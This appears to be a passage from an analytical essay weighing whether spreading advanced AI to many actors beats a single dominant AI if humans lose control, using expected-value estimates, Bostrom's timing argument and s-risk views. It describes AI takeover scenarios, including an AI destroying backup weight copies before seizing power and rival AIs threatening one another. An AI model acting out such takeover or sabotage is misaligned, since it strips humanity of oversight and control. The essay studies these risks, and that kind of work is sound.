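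These estimates count against having more AIs. A single AI would have about a 68 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) of sparing people. Even if several AIs raised the chance of concern to 95 percent, they would be worse for people if their rivalry led to more than a 28 percent chance that concern wasn't enough. Adding AIs can help more when a single AI is less likely to care. One commenter put the chance that an AI would care at no more than 10 to 15 percent, but most of that came from the possibility that AIs would spare people in order to trade with aliens, a motive that would affect all the AIs at once. The commenter put the chance that training itself would make an AI care at only about 1 percent.

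Whether the trade is worth making also depends on how well survivors would fare. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it goes well and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is 42. Bostrom uses this threshold to compare launching with never launching, and says it doesn't by itself imply any policy.

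On this scale, keeping control is worth so much that small changes in c can outweigh large changes in the death toll. Suppose half of humanity would survive a singleton and 80 percent would survive several AIs. This is much more optimistic about several AIs than Redwood's reasoning supports. If survivors live another 40 years, u is 20/1,400 and m is 32/1,400, which puts the break-even at about 0.9 percent. If the AIs also cure aging for the survivors, u is 0.5 and m is 0.8, which puts it at about 51 percent. A person who cares mainly about the living should therefore consider what life under AI rule would be like as well as how many people would survive.

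Most people don't value every extra year equally. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. In one of his models, value rises more slowly than the number of years, roughly as years to the power 0.74. Another 40 years is then worth 7 percent as much as 1,400 years, instead of 3 percent, and the lower break-even rises from 0.9 to 2.2 percent.

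Getting AI sooner could help or harm people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI goes well, having it a year sooner could give those 62 million people 1,400 more years each, or 87 billion years of life in all. If AI instead takes over and kills half of humanity, having it a year sooner loses about 4 billion years of life. Hurrying loses more years than it gains if c is below about 4 percent, even before counting any extra danger from the rush. A pessimist who puts c at 1 percent should count the faster race as a drawback, while an optimist might see it as a benefit.

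Bostrom often favors moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then waiting briefly before using it. Researchers could learn very fast in the first weeks or months with the real system, and fairly fast for about a year afterward. Diffusion would bring rivals closer and make that pause harder to take, just when Bostrom expects it to be most useful.

In *full speed ahead*, Häggström classes the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's calculations depend heavily on values that people would reasonably dispute, such as whether a 1,400-year life is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year one. Old and very ill people also have more to gain from faster AI development than young people do, so even a correct average would hide a conflict between the two groups.

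### Priority to preventing extreme suffering

Some people think the most important goal for the future is to avoid suffering on an enormous scale, a danger researchers call an s-risk. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several ways it could happen. AIs might create miserable digital workers because they were cheap, or run detailed simulations in which the inhabitants suffered. Rival AIs might cause suffering as a tactic in a conflict. Cruel people might gain control of powerful AIs.

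A nearly successful attempt at alignment could also go badly wrong. An AI that ignored people would have no reason to hurt them, but one trained to reduce suffering might, through a small error, try to increase it. OpenAI once made a harmless mistake of this kind, when a bug caused a language model to produce the kind of responses that people rated worst.

Having several AIs wouldn't change the expected amount of suffering from such errors if each AI were as likely to have one as a single AI would be, and each held an equal share of resources. Ten AIs would be more likely than one to include a cruel AI, but each cruel AI would control only a tenth of the resources. The main difference comes from threats that rival AIs might carry out against each other.

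For this view, the formula uses chances of enormous suffering instead of values. Suppose the chance is 2 percent if people keep control, 3 percent under a singleton and 6 percent under several AIs. Diffusion then raises the overall chance at every value of c, for example from 4.2 to 5.1 percent when c is 1 percent. If the chance is instead 6 percent under a singleton and 3 percent under several AIs, diffusion lowers the overall chance whenever c is below about 61 percent.

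In both cases c matters much less than on the other views, because human control is only slightly safer than a takeover. DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces the danger, because people who controlled AI might spread life through space without preventing its suffering, aligned AIs could serve a malevolent ruler, and better alignment could make disastrous near-misses more common. DiGiovanni thinks research on how AIs can avoid destructive conflicts is a safer choice.

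A coup would particularly worry someone with this view. Davidson thinks that people are more likely than AIs to hurt others out of sadism or revenge, and a ruler with loyal AIs could keep doing so indefinitely. Sharing access among several trusted groups would reduce that danger without adding rival AIs that might threaten each other.

### Choosing when to act

A pessimist's estimate of c could change a lot over the next few years. It could improve if alignment methods work better on strong AIs than expected or if governments agree to stop, and it could worsen if companies catch their AIs planning to seize power.

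Suppose a pessimist in the original example thinks c is equally likely to be 1 percent or 15 percent, and could find out which by waiting. Spreading AI now has an expected value of 0.092, and never spreading it has an expected value of 0.104. Waiting, then spreading AI only if c is 1 percent, has an expected value of 0.108. If a late release raised π by only half as much, waiting would give about 0.105, which is still better than the other two options.

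Waiting to release a model has value only because a release is permanent. A government can withdraw a subsidy for a new laboratory, though by then the laboratory may have sped up everyone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for research on making models unlearn dangerous abilities and on tracing harmful models after release. If that research succeeded, releasing a model too early would do less harm, which is another reason to wait for the results.

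The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one way to judge an open release, which is by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The benefit to a pessimist also depends on what the release adds. A model that resembles those already available adds little danger and hardly changes π. Only a model that nobody else can match could shift π much, and such a model also adds the most danger.

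Waiting could fail because a sudden takeover might give no warning. A company could leave copies of its weights with several governments, which would release them only if most agreed that people had lost control. But an AI planning a takeover would have a strong reason to destroy those copies first, and a false alarm would release the model for good. Someone who expects no warning has a stronger case for acting early, but should be confident that c is below the break-even, since they could not correct a mistake later.

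Other measures affect the outcome only if people lose control. Forethought's *Project Ideas* proposes studying which parts of an AI's character developers can easily influence, so that even a misaligned AI would have somewhat better dispositions. For instance, a developer might find a way to make an AI less spiteful or more willing to bargain. If this raised both m and u by 0.01, someone who puts c at 1 percent would gain 0.0099, slightly more than from spreading AI in the original example. At 10 percent, the gain would still be 0.009, while spreading AI would result in a loss of 0.018.

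This work could fail too. People who can't align an AI may also be unable to make it less spiteful, and a small improvement in training might not last through years of competition. But the work doesn't speed up the race or give anyone dangerous tools, so a pessimist loses little by trying it first.

*Project ideas for making transformative AI go well*, which introduces the same series, points out that many projects are useful whether or not people keep control. Davidson suggests one that could be especially useful. A company could train an AI programmer in a simulated workplace with colleagues and customers, rather than only on solitary tasks with automatic scoring, and sometimes reward it for being honest and considerate. The AI might then be less likely to seize power, and if it did, the outcome might be better for people.

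Preventing autocracy would also help in many futures, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* treats it as a key way to keep humanity's options open. One of the paper's goals is to keep autocracies from dominating the world after advanced AI arrives. But democracies might pursue that goal by keeping a long lead over their rivals, which is nearly the opposite of spreading the strongest AI to more countries. A pessimist who supports both preventing autocracy and spreading AI has to decide which danger is greater before helping to publish a leading model.
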